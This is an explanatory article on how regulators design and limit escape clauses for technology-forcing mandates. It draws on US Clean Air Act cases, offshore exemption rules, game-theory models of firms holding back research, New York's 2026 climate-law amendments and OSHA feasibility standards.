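# Escape clauses for mandates that cannot be met: how regulators design, grant and limit them

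## What an escape clause is and what its parts are

An escape clause, in regulatory law, is a provision that lets a named authority relax a legal duty when nobody can meet it, or when meeting it would cost more than the law expects anyone to pay. Such clauses belong to mandates, which are legal duties to reach a stated result by a stated date, such as an emission limit for new cars or a yearly quantity of renewable fuel. Companies can meet many mandates by buying equipment already on the market, so impossibility rarely comes up. It comes up when a legislature deliberately requires a result beyond existing technology, so that industry has to develop something new. Lawyers call such a mandate technology-forcing.

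The same questions now arise with artificial intelligence. Several AI companies have promised to have specific safeguards ready before their models reach certain capabilities, without knowing whether the safeguards will exist in time. Lawmakers have also begun to write feasibility provisions into AI statutes.

### Why legislatures order what nobody can yet do

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, describe technology-forcing as setting a standard that existing technology cannot meet in order to "internalise external costs", which means making producers bear harms, such as illness from smoke, that otherwise fall on other people. The strategy is the exception even in the US Clean Air Act, which supplies much of the law on the subject. A few provisions use it, but most of the Act's emission standards are based on what available technologies achieve and cost, according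 to the Environmental Protection Agency's overview, *Setting Emissions Standards Based on Technology Performance*.

Congress took this course in 1970. The House of Representatives wanted states to meet health-based air standards "within a reasonable time". The Senate wanted them met within three years, whether or not that was possible, and the law set a three-year deadline. Union Electric, a St. Louis electric company, later argued that it could not meet Missouri's sulfur dioxide limits. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that EPA had no power to reject a state's plan as infeasible. The Court said Congress had meant to force the development of controls that "might at the time appear to be economically or technologically infeasible". A state could even choose to lose an industry that could not comply.

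The main reason for such a harsh rule is that a company that can escape a duty by failing to invent something has little reason to invent it. Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985), in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, reviewed about fifteen years of industrial responses to regulation and concluded that stringency has more influence than any other factor on whether regulation produces innovation.

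*Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation* (McGarity, 1994) describes how companies came forward with substitutes for the pesticide mirex once the government agreed to phase it out. In the 1970s the US Department of Agriculture sprayed mirex from bombers over hundreds of southern counties to kill fire ants. Mirex caused cancer in laboratory mice, but EPA was also moving to cancel the only registered substitute, and officials feared that the ants would spread unchecked. Lawyers at EPA and the Environmental Defense Fund answered that companies would produce new ant killers once the government stopped giving mirex away, because only then would there be a market for them. The parties settled on a two-year phase-out, and four companies applied to register substitutes well before it ended.

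*Impossibility* (1974), a comment in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, describes the choice a court faces when the substitute does not arrive. The court can enforce the standard, which may close down an entire industry, or refuse to enforce it and leave people exposed to the hazard that the legislature passed the law to remove. An escape clause gives the authority a third option and sets the conditions for it before any particular company is in trouble.

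An escape clause can weaken the mandate it belongs to. Once it became clear that EPA would extend or ignore the Clean Air Act's deadlines, McGarity writes, the air standards quickly lost their power to force companies to develop new technology. Exceptions can also attract new businesses. When EPA gave small refiners extra time to take lead out of gasoline, new companies called "blenders" bought cheap foreign gasoline, mixed in leaded fuel and sold the result under the small refiners' exemption. So a drafter has to write a clause that helps a company in real difficulty without giving other companies a reason to count on it.

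### One clause taken apart

A short US regulation on offshore air pollution contains nearly all the parts an escape clause can have. In 1990 Congress ordered EPA to control emissions from drilling platforms and similar sources on the outer continental shelf, the seabed beyond state waters. Sources within 25 miles of a state's seaward boundary must meet the same requirements as a plant on the corresponding shore, while sources farther out must meet only federal ones. The rule initially affected 23 platforms off California and some exploratory drilling off Alaska, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA issues offshore air pollution regulations*. Wind farm developers have since applied for permits too, according to EPA's *Outer Continental Shelf Air Permits*.

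This is a mild case of the problem, since the rule mainly applies land requirements at sea, where equipment designed for land may not fit or may be dangerous. The escape clause is section 55.7 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations (40 CFR 55.7), quoted below from *§ 55.7 Exemptions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition.

The applicant is the individual source, in practice the company that runs it. A company that needs a permit must send its request with the permit application. If it needs no permit, it has 60 days after EPA issues the requirement. Under both rules, companies have to claim impossibility early. Union Electric, by contrast, took its claim to court only after EPA had notified it of a violation.

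The next part is the trigger, the condition that the applicant must show before any relief is possible. Here the condition is that compliance is "technically infeasible or will cause an unreasonable threat to health and safety". Cost is not a ground for relief. The company must supply information that demonstrates one of the two conditions, so it carries the burden of proof and loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

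Either EPA's Administrator or a "delegated agency" (a state or local body to which EPA has given the job) makes the decision. Three states, and four local authorities in California, hold that power. A delegated agency must consult the Coast Guard and the Minerals Management Service, an Interior Department agency whose offshore duties other bureaus have since taken over. If the three do not agree within 90 days, the request goes automatically to EPA. Under the regulation, the authority "may" grant relief, so it can refuse even when the company has proved its case.

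The decision-maker also has deadlines. For a request without a permit application, EPA or the delegated agency has 90 days to propose an answer. If it proposes to grant the request, the public has 30 days to comment, and the final decision is due within 30 days after that, about five months in all. A refusal by EPA is final at once, so the public has no chance to comment on it. After a final decision, the company or anyone who commented has 30 days to ask the Administrator to review it.

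A successful applicant must still meet a substitute requirement "equal to or as close in stringency to the original requirement as possible", which it has to propose in its request. It must also make up what the regulation calls residual emissions. These are the emissions under the substitute minus the emissions under the original requirement, according to the definition reprinted by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher.

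Suppose a platform emits 100 tons of a pollutant a year. The original requirement would cut that to 10 tons, and the substitute only to 30. The residual is 20 tons, which the company must offset with reductions elsewhere. The offset ratio is one to one for an existing source within 25 miles of the boundary. New sources there follow the onshore area's offset rules, or one to one if it has none, and EPA sets the ratio farther out. The parent statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, allows only reductions in actual emissions that the Act does not already require. It also requires the Administrator to put the findings behind each exemption in writing.

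Section 55.7 has no end date and does not require the company or the agency to look again if suitable equipment later comes on the market. Other clauses in the same body of law do set limits. A postponement under section 110(f) of the 1970 Clean Air Act could last no more than one year, and Congress struck out a Senate provision that would have allowed consecutive renewals. The governor, not the company, applied for it. EPA had to find that the source had made good-faith efforts, that the technology was unavailable, that interim measures would reduce the harm, and that the source's continued operation was essential to national security or to public health or welfare. If EPA made all four findings, the Administrator "shall grant" the postponement.

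So section 110(f) was much harder to qualify for than section 55.7, and it left the Administrator less freedom once a source did. It also required no offsets. Two clauses can both excuse a company that lacks the technology and still differ in almost every other part, so the trigger's wording alone is a poor guide to how generous a clause is.

### Forms of relief

Relief, meaning whatever the clause gives, comes in several forms:

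- Suspension: the authority puts the requirement on hold or moves its date, and the same requirement returns later. Section 110(f) worked this way, as did the one-year delay that car makers could seek from the 1970 emission limits.
- Waiver: the authority lowers or lifts the requirement for everyone it binds, as EPA can do with the yearly volumes in the US biofuel mandate.
- Exemption: the authority releases a named plant, firm, product or use, and the requirement stands for the rest. Section 55.7 is an example.
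- Alternative payment: the regulated party pays a set price for each unit by which it falls short.
- Amendment: the authority rewrites the target itself, and the old one disappears.

Statutes do not use these words consistently. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, calls relief a "waiver" if Congress expressly authorized it and an "exemption" if the authority is only implied. The "innovation waivers" that Ashford and colleagues studied, which allow a firm to miss a standard while it develops a better technology, are exemptions by this report's definitions because they go to individual firms. The name of an unfamiliar clause is therefore a less reliable guide than whom the relief covers and whether the old requirement comes back.

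Whether a change counts as an amendment or one of the other forms can determine how strict a test it must pass. In *Train v. NRDC* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that EPA could treat a state variance, which relaxes a plan's limits for a particular source, as a revision of the plan if the state would still meet the national air standard on time. Such a variance did not have to pass the strict test of section 110(f). A regulator can therefore change the limit on one plant fairly freely if the larger target will still be met on time, and needs the escape clause only when it will not.

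ACUS also advised agencies to announce how long each waiver or exemption lasts, "even if indefinite", and to consider revising a regulation after approving many similar requests. The second recommendation implies that a rule many parties cannot follow should be amended.

### Feasibility in the standard or in the clause

A law can also deal with impossibility without an escape clause, by putting the word "feasible" or "available" into the duty itself. Major new sources of air pollution in the United States, for example, must use the "best available control technology". EPA's *Issue Group 2 (Technical Feasibility)* (2010), a working-group paper on applying that standard to greenhouse gases, describes the procedure. The applicant lists the candidate technologies and may then strike out those it can show to be technically infeasible. Costs are considered in a later step, and the permitting authority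 then sets a limit based on the remaining technologies.

The applicant bears the burden of proof under the "best available" standard, much as in section 55.7. If the applicant succeeds, the next technology on the list becomes the basis for the limit, and the company does not have to offset the difference. Under section 55.7, the original requirement stays in force as the benchmark, and the company has to offset the gap between it and the substitute. Section 55.7 also creates a public record, so anyone can count the exemptions and read the reasons for them, whereas a standard that already adjusts to what is feasible produces no exemptions.

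Meyers (2011), in testimony to a House subcommittee, described an earlier Senate amendment under which any technology that the government required offshore had to be "feasible" and safe. The enacted offshore law has almost the same two conditions, but puts them in the exemption instead of the duty. An offshore operator is therefore bound by the onshore requirement unless it makes a written case for an exemption and offers a substitute.

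A single adjective in the duty can also lead to argument about the whole scheme. The 1970 Act required states to meet the health standards "as expeditiously as practicable" and in any case within three years. In *Union Electric* the company's side argued that judging what is practicable requires asking what is possible, so infeasibility had to count. The Court relied on the fixed deadline to reject this argument, which would have been much stronger without it.

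### Technical and economic infeasibility

*The Limits of Judicial Review Under the Clean Air Act*, a law review note published while *Union Electric* was before the Supreme Court, put "infeasibility" among words so vague that they are "quintessentially lawyers' words". Separating technical from economic infeasibility removes much of the vagueness. Technical infeasibility means that no available method can meet the requirement, whatever the cost. Economic infeasibility means that a method exists but costs more than the law expects the regulated party to bear. The 1974 comment *Impossibility*, following the legal scholar Frank Grad, gives tighter definitions. A technical claim holds if nobody has demonstrated a method on a commercial scale, and an economic claim holds if the cost of an available method would end the activity.

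A 1939 New York case shows how easily a claim that no method exists can stand in for a claim that the method costs too much. The city prosecuted the steamship company Cunard White Star over smoke from its ships. The state's highest court sided with the company because compliance was not "practicable". Three dissenting judges pointed out that the crew could have prevented the smoke by firing the boilers one at a time. The company fired them all at once because that was cheaper and more convenient. Since a method existed, the company's claim was economic, and it was weak because nobody suggested that lighting the boilers in sequence would put the company out of business.

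Union Electric made both claims about the same power plants. In the Eighth Circuit's *Union Electric Company, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1975), the judges summarized its case as impossibility "because of cost factors". Before the U.S. Supreme Court, its lawyer argued that nobody had invented a scrubber, a device that removes sulfur from flue gas, that could meet the limit. The cost claim depends on the company's accounts and on how much loss the law requires a company to bear, while the technical claim depends on engineering evidence. Only the technical claim would count under section 55.7.

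## Deciding whether a mandate needs an escape clause

A legislature that orders something nobody can yet do has to expect that some companies will fail. If the law has no escape clause, the authority must punish a company that spent years on research in the same way as one that spent nothing. A clause lets the authority spare the first company, but it also gives every company less reason to do the research. The choice depends on how much research a clause would discourage, and on whether the authority would enforce the penalties without one.

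### Why a company may choose to fail

Dennis Yao (1988), in *Strategic Responses to Automobile Emissions Control*, used game theory to study how car makers respond to technology-forcing limits like those in the 1970 Clean Air Act. Yao assumed that the industry knows more than the regulator about how hard the problem is. The regulator sets a standard, then uses the results to set the standard for a second period. Good results lead to a tougher standard, while poor ones suggest that the technology is out of reach. The industry therefore has a reason to do less research in the first period than it otherwise would. If it underfunds that research, its engineers can truthfully report that they have no solution.

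The argument is weaker where companies compete hard. If one car maker meets the limit, the regulator learns that the limit is achievable, and the others can no longer claim otherwise. Holding back works best where a few companies share an interest in all missing the limit, or where the mandate binds only one company.

*Markets and Regulatory Hold-Up Problems* (Hans Gersbach and Amihai Glazer, 1999) showed that companies can gain from delay even when they have nothing to hide. In its model, companies first decide whether to make an investment they cannot undo, such as buying equipment that makes it cheaper to cut pollution. The government then decides whether to impose the regulation. If enough companies have invested, compliance is cheap and the government goes ahead. If too few have, compliance would be very expensive, and a government that cares about this cost backs down. The companies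 foresee this, so they do not invest. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

Gersbach and Glazer's remedy was to issue tradable permits, each of which allows its holder to emit a set amount. A company that cuts its emissions can sell spare permits to companies that do not, so it can gain by investing even if its competitors don't invest.

A regulator can reduce the problem in Yao's model by hiring engineers who can independently judge what the industry could achieve. Better information would not help the government in Gersbach and Glazer's model, which already knows that the companies could have prepared but finds it too costly to enforce the mandate. Leaving out the escape clause would not help either, because a legislature can always amend the law.

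### A worked example

Suppose a company must decide whether to spend 40 on research. Without research it has a 10% chance of being able to comply, perhaps because a supplier offers a solution. With research the chance is 80%. Compliance then costs another 20. If the company fails to comply, the authority fines it 200, or nothing if it grants relief. Let *r* be the probability of relief, and suppose for now that *r* is the same whether or not the company did the research.

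With research, the company pays 40 for certain, has an 80% chance of paying 20 to comply, and has a 20% chance of failing and risking the fine:

40 + (0.8 × 20) + (0.2 × 200 × (1 − *r*)) = 96 − 40*r*

Without research, it has a 10% chance of paying 20 and a 90% chance of risking the fine:

(0.1 × 20) + (0.9 × 200 × (1 − *r*)) = 182 − 180*r*

Research is worthwhile when the first figure is lower than the second. This requires 140*r* to be less than 86, so *r* must be below about 61%.

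| Chance of relief for a failing company | Expected cost with research | Expected cost without research |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96 | 182 |
| 25% | 86 | 137 |
| 50% | 76 | 92 |
| 61.4% | 71 | 71 |
| 75% | 66 | 47 |
| 100% | 56 | 2 |

Both columns fall as relief becomes more likely, but the right-hand one falls much faster. The company that did nothing fails 90% of the time, so it benefits far more from relief than the company that did the research, which fails 20% of the time.

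Now suppose that only companies that tried can get relief. A company that does no research expects to pay 182 whatever the value of *r*. One that does the research expects to pay 96 if the authority never grants relief and 56 if it always does. Research is the cheaper choice at every value of *r*, so the authority can grant relief freely to companies that try and fail without weakening the mandate.

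In practice the authority will sometimes misjudge which companies tried. Suppose it excuses every failing company that did research, but also excuses some idle ones by mistake. A company that does research expects to pay 56, while an idle company expects to pay 182 minus 180 times the share of failing idle companies that the authority excuses. Research is still the less expensive choice as long as that share is below 70%. A rough test of effort is therefore much better than none, which is one argument for conditions like the good-faith requirement in the 1970 Act.

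Sham research is a bigger danger than honest error. If a company could satisfy the authority and be certain of relief by spending 5 on a token laboratory, it would expect to pay 7 in all, compared with 56 for real research, so almost any company would choose the token laboratory.

Without a clause, *r* is zero, and the company expects to pay 96 with research and 182 without, so research is clearly the better choice. One in five of the companies that do the research still fails and pays the full fine. Whether that fine does any good depends on how much research improves the chance of success. If research raised the chance only from 10% to 15%, the company would expect to pay 213 with research and 182 without, so it would do none, even with no hope of relief. The authority would collect fines and get no new technology. A clause does little harm to such a mandate, since there is no effort for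 it to discourage.

This assumes that companies get no relief under a law without an escape clause. If they think there is a better than 61% chance that the legislature will excuse everyone, they will behave as they would under a badly written clause. A clause open only to companies that tried to comply would then produce more research than a strict law that nobody expects to be enforced.

### Making the escape cost something

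An authority that cannot tell who tried to comply can borrow an approach from the study of trade treaties. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, 2001) models governments that have promised each other low trade barriers and deal with one another repeatedly. The pressure at home to protect an industry rises and falls unpredictably. A treaty with no escape clause works until the pressure on some government is so great that it breaks its promise, which can destroy the whole arrangement. An escape clause lets a government under unusual pressure break the promise temporarily, in return for a penalty that the parties agreed in advance.

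In this model, if the cost of using the clause is too low, governments use it constantly and the treaty is worth little. If the cost is too high, they hardly ever use it, and the risk of a complete breakdown returns. At the right level, a government pays only when the pressure is exceptional. The treaty organization's main job is to confirm that the government has paid, so that the others know it intends to go on cooperating. It does not have to force anyone to pay. Rosendorff and Milner also found that a clause makes the treaty easier to agree, because governments worry less about being stuck with a bad bargain.

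In the example above, research costs the company 40, plus 14 because the company is more likely to end up paying for compliance, and it cuts the chance of failure by 70 percentage points. Research is therefore worthwhile whenever failing would cost the company more than about 77 (54 divided by 0.7). An authority could excuse every failing company without examining its research, provided that relief cost each of them more than 77, for example through a payment in place of compliance. But companies that did everything possible would pay the charge too.

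The analogy with treaties has limits. A government that uses an escape clause in a trade treaty still wants the treaty to survive, because it gains from other governments' low trade barriers, but a company under an emission limit may welcome the end of the limit. A regulator therefore cannot count on companies to use a clause sparingly to preserve the system, and has to rely more on the charge to limit its use.

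### Asking a court to supply the clause

Companies and agencies have sometimes asked courts to treat infeasibility as an excuse where the legislature did not provide one. The Supreme Court refused in *Union Electric*, but its decision was less harsh on the company than it sounds. According to the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), Missouri had kept the power to grant variances, and the company had already received one-year variances for its three St. Louis plants. Two had expired, and the company was applying for extensions, when EPA stepped in.

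The Court in *Union Electric* also listed other points at which a company could plead infeasibility. A company could ask the state for special treatment while the state was drafting its plan, and it could challenge the refusal of a variance in state court. Besides the postponement under section 110(f), a governor could ask EPA for a two-year extension when submitting the plan. Even when a company was breaking the limits, EPA could give it a "reasonable" time to comply instead of going to court. The Court took these provisions as support for its ruling, because Congress had already allowed claims of infeasibility where they would do little to delay clean air, and there was no need to add another.

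Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger, agreed with the result but found it hard to believe that Congress would keep such an absolute position if a city were about to lose its electricity. This resembles Gersbach and Glazer's argument that some threats are so costly to carry out that nobody should expect the government to do so.

Fifty years later the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, extended the reasoning to an agency that wanted to be lenient. *Committee for a Better Arvin v. U.S. EPA* (2026) concerned California's San Joaquin Valley, which has more than four million people and some of the worst air in the United States. Section 172(c)(9) of the Clean Air Act requires states with such areas to keep "contingency measures" in reserve, meaning extra controls that take effect automatically if the area misses a deadline or falls behind schedule.

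California proposed stricter limits on wood burning, dust controls on more open land, and smog checks for more cars. These measures would cut enough fine particles, but not enough nitrogen oxides, gases that form fine particles in the air, even though EPA had already lowered the reduction it expected. EPA approved the measures anyway in October 2024, finding that California had shown further measures were infeasible.

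Environmental groups sued, and in August 2026 the court ruled for them by two votes to one. Judge Salvador Mendoza wrote that EPA had plucked a feasibility exemption "out of thin air". Section 172(c)(9) does not mention feasibility, while several other parts of the Act do, including another part of section 172. The court reasoned that Congress probably left the word out on purpose. It also relied on *Union Electric*, in which the Supreme Court refused to find a feasibility exception even in the phrase "as expeditiously as practicable". That made it hard to find one in "specific measures to be undertaken". The court added that the exemption would let states shrink their reserve measures whenever they could explain why more was difficult, which would defeat the measures' purpose.

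Judge Daniel Bress dissented, arguing that the ruling forces states to adopt infeasible measures or face escalating sanctions. Bress also thought the majority had misunderstood what EPA meant by "feasible". Contingency measures must take effect without further action by the state, and EPA expects that to happen within 60 days. California had considered requiring electric water heaters and furnaces, but manufacturers would need time to design and produce them, and officials would have to change building standards. The state had also considered pollution controls on restaurant charbroilers. EPA contacted the two places that already had such a rule, New York City and the San Francisco Bay Area, and neither knew of any controls that had been installed. Bress argued that such measures fail the conditions Congress set in section 172(c)(9), so rejecting them requires no exemption.

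This argument is strong on the individual measures but weaker on the total, since EPA had set a target and then excused California for missing it. But section 172(c)(9) gives no figure for the total either, and the majority declined to say which of EPA's two targets was right. California therefore has to produce something better without knowing how much would be enough. The court left the existing measures in force in the meantime because the valley would otherwise have had none. Its ruling covers only this one provision.

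Even so, the case makes it riskier to leave a clause out. The majority declined to consider EPA's 173 single-spaced pages of analysis supporting its view of what was feasible, because the dispute was about the agency's legal power. Until 2024, a federal court would have accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, so agencies now have much less room to create relief by interpretation. A drafter who wants relief from a particular duty to be available should write it into that duty, because courts may take an express clause elsewhere in the law as evidence that Congress deliberately left it out of this one.

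### How New York's climate mandate ended

In New York, the state itself argued that it could not meet a mandate. The Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act of 2019 required the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 40% below their 1990 level by 2030 and to 85% below it by 2050. The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) had to turn these percentages into limits, and a 22-member council then had to draw up a plan. Both met their deadlines. Finally, DEC had to issue regulations by about January 1, 2024 that would "ensure" compliance with the limits.

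DEC never issued them. Kinniburgh (2025) reports in *New York Is Violating Its Flagship Climate Law, Judge Rules* that state agencies spent two years preparing a "cap and invest" program, which would have charged companies for their emissions and spent the money on climate projects. They had finished draft rules by the beginning of 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul shelved the program. Four environmental and community groups sued in March.

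Justice Julian Schreibman of the Albany County Supreme Court, a trial court, ruled for them in October in *Decision & Order* (2025). DEC had told the court in August that issuing the regulations was "infeasible". Schreibman concluded that DEC was pleading economic infeasibility, in the terms used above, because its objection was that the 2030 goal would impose costs that "consumers simply cannot bear". He ruled out the other explanations. DEC had the expertise, it had enough time, since one version of the regulations was already final or nearly so, and it did not maintain that the cuts were scientifically unachievable.

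Schreibman did not decide whether DEC was right about the costs, because the legislature had required a specific result and had not authorized DEC to weigh costs against benefits. DEC's lawyer argued that earlier New York cases did not apply because this one was more "complicated". In those cases, courts had ordered New York City to set up a recycling program and, despite the mayor's argument that the city was short of money, to fund an independent budget office. Schreibman replied that courts have no good way to decide when a duty has become too complicated for an agency to obey. Such a test would also give the agency back a choice that the legislature had taken away.

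Schreibman thought DEC had two lawful options. It could issue regulations that complied and leave the politicians to deal with the results, or ask the legislature to change the law. Schreibman set a deadline of February 6, 2026, so that the legislature, due to return in January, could act first.

A footnote in the decision mentions the groups' argument that DEC's own delay may have caused part of the projected cost. The logic is the same in Gersbach and Glazer's model, except that companies cause the delay. The longer they all put off preparing, the more expensive the deadline becomes to meet and the stronger the case for abandoning it.

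The state appealed, which suspended the February deadline, according to the National Law Review's *New York’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Amends Climate Act and SEQRA*. In the same month, the administration published estimates of the cost of meeting the 2030 target. Upstate New York households that heat with oil or gas could pay more than $4,100 extra a year, according to the National Law Review's *New York Budget Amends the State’s Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act* (2026). "We cannot meet the current timelines without driving energy costs higher," Hochul said in May, quoted in WXXI News' *Rolling back NY’s climate law, Gov. Hochul says she’s living in ‘reality’* (2026).

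Environmental groups replied that the estimates rested on unreasonable assumptions about how the state would meet the target, according to WXXI News' *State Legislature votes to roll back NY’s landmark climate law* (2026). They also blamed Hochul for much of the delay. Outside experts disagreed more about the causes than the facts. By 2026 the state had no chance of meeting the 2030 target without drastic taxes or bans on fossil fuels, according to Grist's *New York backtracked on its climate goals. Here’s why*. Some people blamed the Trump administration's attacks on renewable energy, others state politicians who had backed natural gas. Al McGartland, formerly EPA's chief economist, told Grist that the target would be very hard to meet because "the economy wasn't cooperating".

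Hochul signed the amendment, which abolished the 2030 target, on May 26, 2026, as part of the state budget. Public.Law's *N.Y. Environmental Conservation Law Section 75-0109* instead requires DEC to write regulations designed to cut emissions by 60% by 2040 "to the maximum extent feasible and cost effective". The regulations are now due at the end of 2028. DEC must consider affordability when it writes them, so it can now weigh costs, which Schreibman had told it that it could not do.

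The target of an 85% cut by 2050 is still binding, but the legislature changed how the state counts emissions, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act* (2026) describes. The state will now measure the warming effect of each gas over 100 years instead of 20, which greatly reduces the weight of methane, a potent but short-lived gas that leaks from natural gas systems. It will no longer count carbon dioxide from biological sources such as wood, or emissions released outside New York from extracting and transporting the fossil fuels the state imports. Hochul argued that the 100-year measure matches the practice of most states and the Paris climate agreement. The measure also brings the state much closer to its targets without any cut in actual emissions.

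An escape clause would probably have damaged the mandate less. It might have required an authority to make findings about the cost, and the 2030 target could have returned after a fixed delay. The amendment instead removed that target permanently and loosened how the remaining one was measured. It also gave relief to everyone regardless of effort, including the department that had missed its deadline.

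But there is a case for doing it this way, because how much New Yorkers should pay to cut emissions is a political question, and Schreibman wanted elected representatives to answer it. Whether they had a fair chance to do so is in dispute. Marcella Mitaynes, a member of the state assembly, told Grist that the changes were "sprung on us", and the legislature passed them in a budget that was nearly eight weeks late. The amendment will effectively end the lawsuit, according to WXXI News. The appeal was due for argument on May 28, two days after Hochul signed.

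The climate law allows relief for individual companies. DEC may set up an "alternative compliance mechanism" for a source that shows that meeting its limit is not technologically feasible and that it has cut emissions as far as practicable. The source must then offset at least as much as it emits, and DEC must review its need for the mechanism after four years. Power plants cannot use it. But the legislature made no provision for DEC failing to issue the regulations. The mechanism would be part of them, so without them companies had no limits to seek relief from.

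### The clause for New York's power grid

The same 2019 law does have an escape clause for electricity. Section 66-p of New York's Public Service Law requires the Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, to run a program that will make 70% of the state's electricity renewable by 2030 and the whole grid emission-free by 2040. Under subdivision 4, the commission "may temporarily suspend or modify the obligations under such program" if it first holds a hearing and makes a finding, according to the official text published by the New York State Senate.

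Caiazza's *New York's Climate Act Is A Massive, Regressive Cost Shift Onto Households* quotes in full the findings that can trigger the clause. The commission can find that the program "impedes the provision of safe and adequate electric service", that it is likely to impair existing obligations and agreements, or that it is related to a significant rise in unpaid bills or disconnections. None of these is a finding that the technology does not exist. The legislature based the trigger on harm to customers, so a shortage of clean power plants matters only if it threatens the electricity supply or customers' ability to pay. The clause also does not require anyone to have tried to meet the targets.

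On January 6, 2026, the Coalition for Safe and Reliable Energy asked the commission to hold a hearing. The coalition consists mostly of business associations and chambers of commerce, along with two members of the council that wrote the state's climate plan. Its *Put Reliability First* (2026) called for a "pragmatic" and balanced energy transition. In its petition, the coalition argued that the state would miss both targets, and that aging power plants and shrinking reserves were making the grid less reliable.

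The most detailed support came from Independent Power Producers of New York (IPPNY), whose members generate most of the state's electricity. IPPNY's *Comments of Independent Power Producers of New York, Inc* (2026) come close to claiming technical infeasibility. Wind and solar plants cannot be turned up on demand, so a grid without emissions also needs clean plants that can, such as small nuclear reactors, hydrogen generators and batteries that can supply power for days. The state's grid operator estimates that New York will need at least 20 gigawatts of such plants by 2040, and perhaps more than 40, but has found that none of these technologies is available at commercial scale. Since 2019 the state has lost 4,315 megawatts of generating capacity and added 2,274. Owners of old gas plants are reluctant to modernize them because the 2040 target might force the plants to close before the owners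 recover the cost.

IPPNY's members would benefit from a relaxed target, which is a reason to treat its figures with caution but does not make them wrong. Its legal argument is looser, because it cited higher energy costs as a ground for suspension, whereas the statute requires a significant rise in unpaid bills or disconnections that the commission finds is related to the program. IPPNY also said that investors hold back when they think long-term commitments may change. That argument can also count against the petition, because suspending the clean-power targets would give the builders of wind farms and batteries the same reason to hold back.

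Ten environmental groups opposed the petition. The New York League of Conservation Voters (NYLCV) gives their reasons in *Environmental Leaders Urge New York’s Public Service Commission to Reject Effort*. They argued that the commission has no authority to change targets that the legislature set, and that in any case nobody had shown that the clause's conditions were met. They blamed high bills on fossil fuel prices, which had risen because of war in the Middle East, and thought that other proceedings already under way were a better place to deal with reliability.

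The PEAK Coalition (2026), a group of environmental justice and clean energy organizations, objected that the petitioners' projections treated current obstacles as permanent. NYSEIA, the solar industry's association, similarly disputed in its *Comments on Petition to Suspend or Modify the Renewable Energy Program* (2026) that an aging fleet and rising demand made a suspension necessary.

The dispute about authority depends on what "the obligations under such program" means. The groups have a reasonable argument that only the legislature can change the targets, and that the commission can relax only what its own program requires, such as how much renewable power a utility must buy. But the program exists to meet the targets, so the authority to relax obligations would be of little use if the commission could never relax the targets. The commission's notice asking for comments did not settle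 the point. It refers to suspending or modifying "the targets or provisions" of the program (reproduced in Caiazza, 2026, *New York Is Being Forced to Consider the Adverse Impacts*). The clause's drafters could have avoided the dispute by stating whether it covers the targets.

The statute's other weakness is that it sets no numerical thresholds. Roger Caiazza, a persistent critic of the climate law, has long asked the state to define what counts as a significant increase in unpaid bills or a threat to adequate service. His complaint is fair whatever one thinks of the law, because without a definition neither side can show whether the facts meet the test.

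On January 28 the commission responded to the petition by inviting comments until March 30, later extended to May 1. When comments closed it had not called a hearing, and IPPNY was still asking for one. On July 1 the commission's staff and the state energy authority released a draft of their regular review of the program. Caiazza discusses the draft in *New York's "Clean Energy" Plan Is Falling Further Behind*. The draft still measured progress toward the targets in section 66-p, even though the legislature had by then abandoned the 2030 target for overall emissions. Subdivision 4, unlike section 55.7, sets no deadline for answering a request, so New York's power companies have to plan their investments without knowing when, or whether, the commission will decide.

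## Wording the test for technical impossibility

Suppose a law limits dust from steel furnaces and lets the regulator relax the limit "if compliance is technically infeasible". One plant has no room for the filter that its competitors use. Another needs a filter that exists only in a laboratory. A third has ordered a filter, but the manufacturer has a two-year waiting list. A fourth could install one immediately, but it would cost more than the plant earns in a year. All four will apply, and the wording does not make clear which of them the legislature meant to help.

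Legal tests for technical impossibility are often only one or two words long. The US air-toxics law uses "not available", security rules for the American power grid use "technically feasible", and EU electronics law uses "impracticable". To make such a phrase usable, a drafter has to decide whether one company's difficulty is enough, how far the technology must be from use, whether cost counts, and whether to rely on a numerical threshold or someone's judgement.

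### One company or the whole industry

A trigger that applies company by company suits a case like a plant with no room for a required filter, and the requirement stays in force for everyone else. But the regulator has to judge each claim on facts that the company controls, and a company that neglected its equipment for years can look much like one whose building has no room.

An industry-wide trigger is harder to abuse, because a single company that complies disproves the claim. But a plant with unusual difficulties gets no relief if its competitors comply, and when the industry does qualify, relief also goes to companies that could have complied.

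US workplace-safety law uses both tests at different times. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires the government to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible" and does not define the phrase. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic meter. At least 800,000 workers in more than 40 industries breathed lead at work. Employers had between one and ten years, depending on the industry, to meet the new limit by changing equipment and working methods, without relying on respirators.

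Earlier OSHA rules had excused employers who could show that such changes were not feasible. The lead rule omitted that excuse and treated any failure to reach the limit as a violation. The Lead Industries Association argued that OSHA therefore had to prove that every workplace in every affected industry could comply. OSHA had already conceded that some could not, for instance during maintenance work in smelters.

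The D.C. Circuit, in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1981), rejected this argument. When OSHA issues a rule, it must show a reasonable possibility that the typical company can meet the limit in most of its operations. That creates a presumption that the industry can comply. Companies can still seek relief later, but they then have to overcome the presumption, and they carry the burden of proof. The court described several ways to do it:

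- A company that needs more time can apply for a temporary variance.
- If OSHA cites a company for a violation, the company can argue in its defense that the limit is technically infeasible for a particular operation.
- It can also argue that the limit has proved infeasible for the whole industry. On technical grounds, it has to be a typical company, or one large enough to show that it made every possible effort.
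- Employers can ask OSHA to write a new rule, and a court might order OSHA to do so if the evidence behind the old one has collapsed.

Even a company that succeeds has to reduce lead as far as it can by other means before it turns to respirators.

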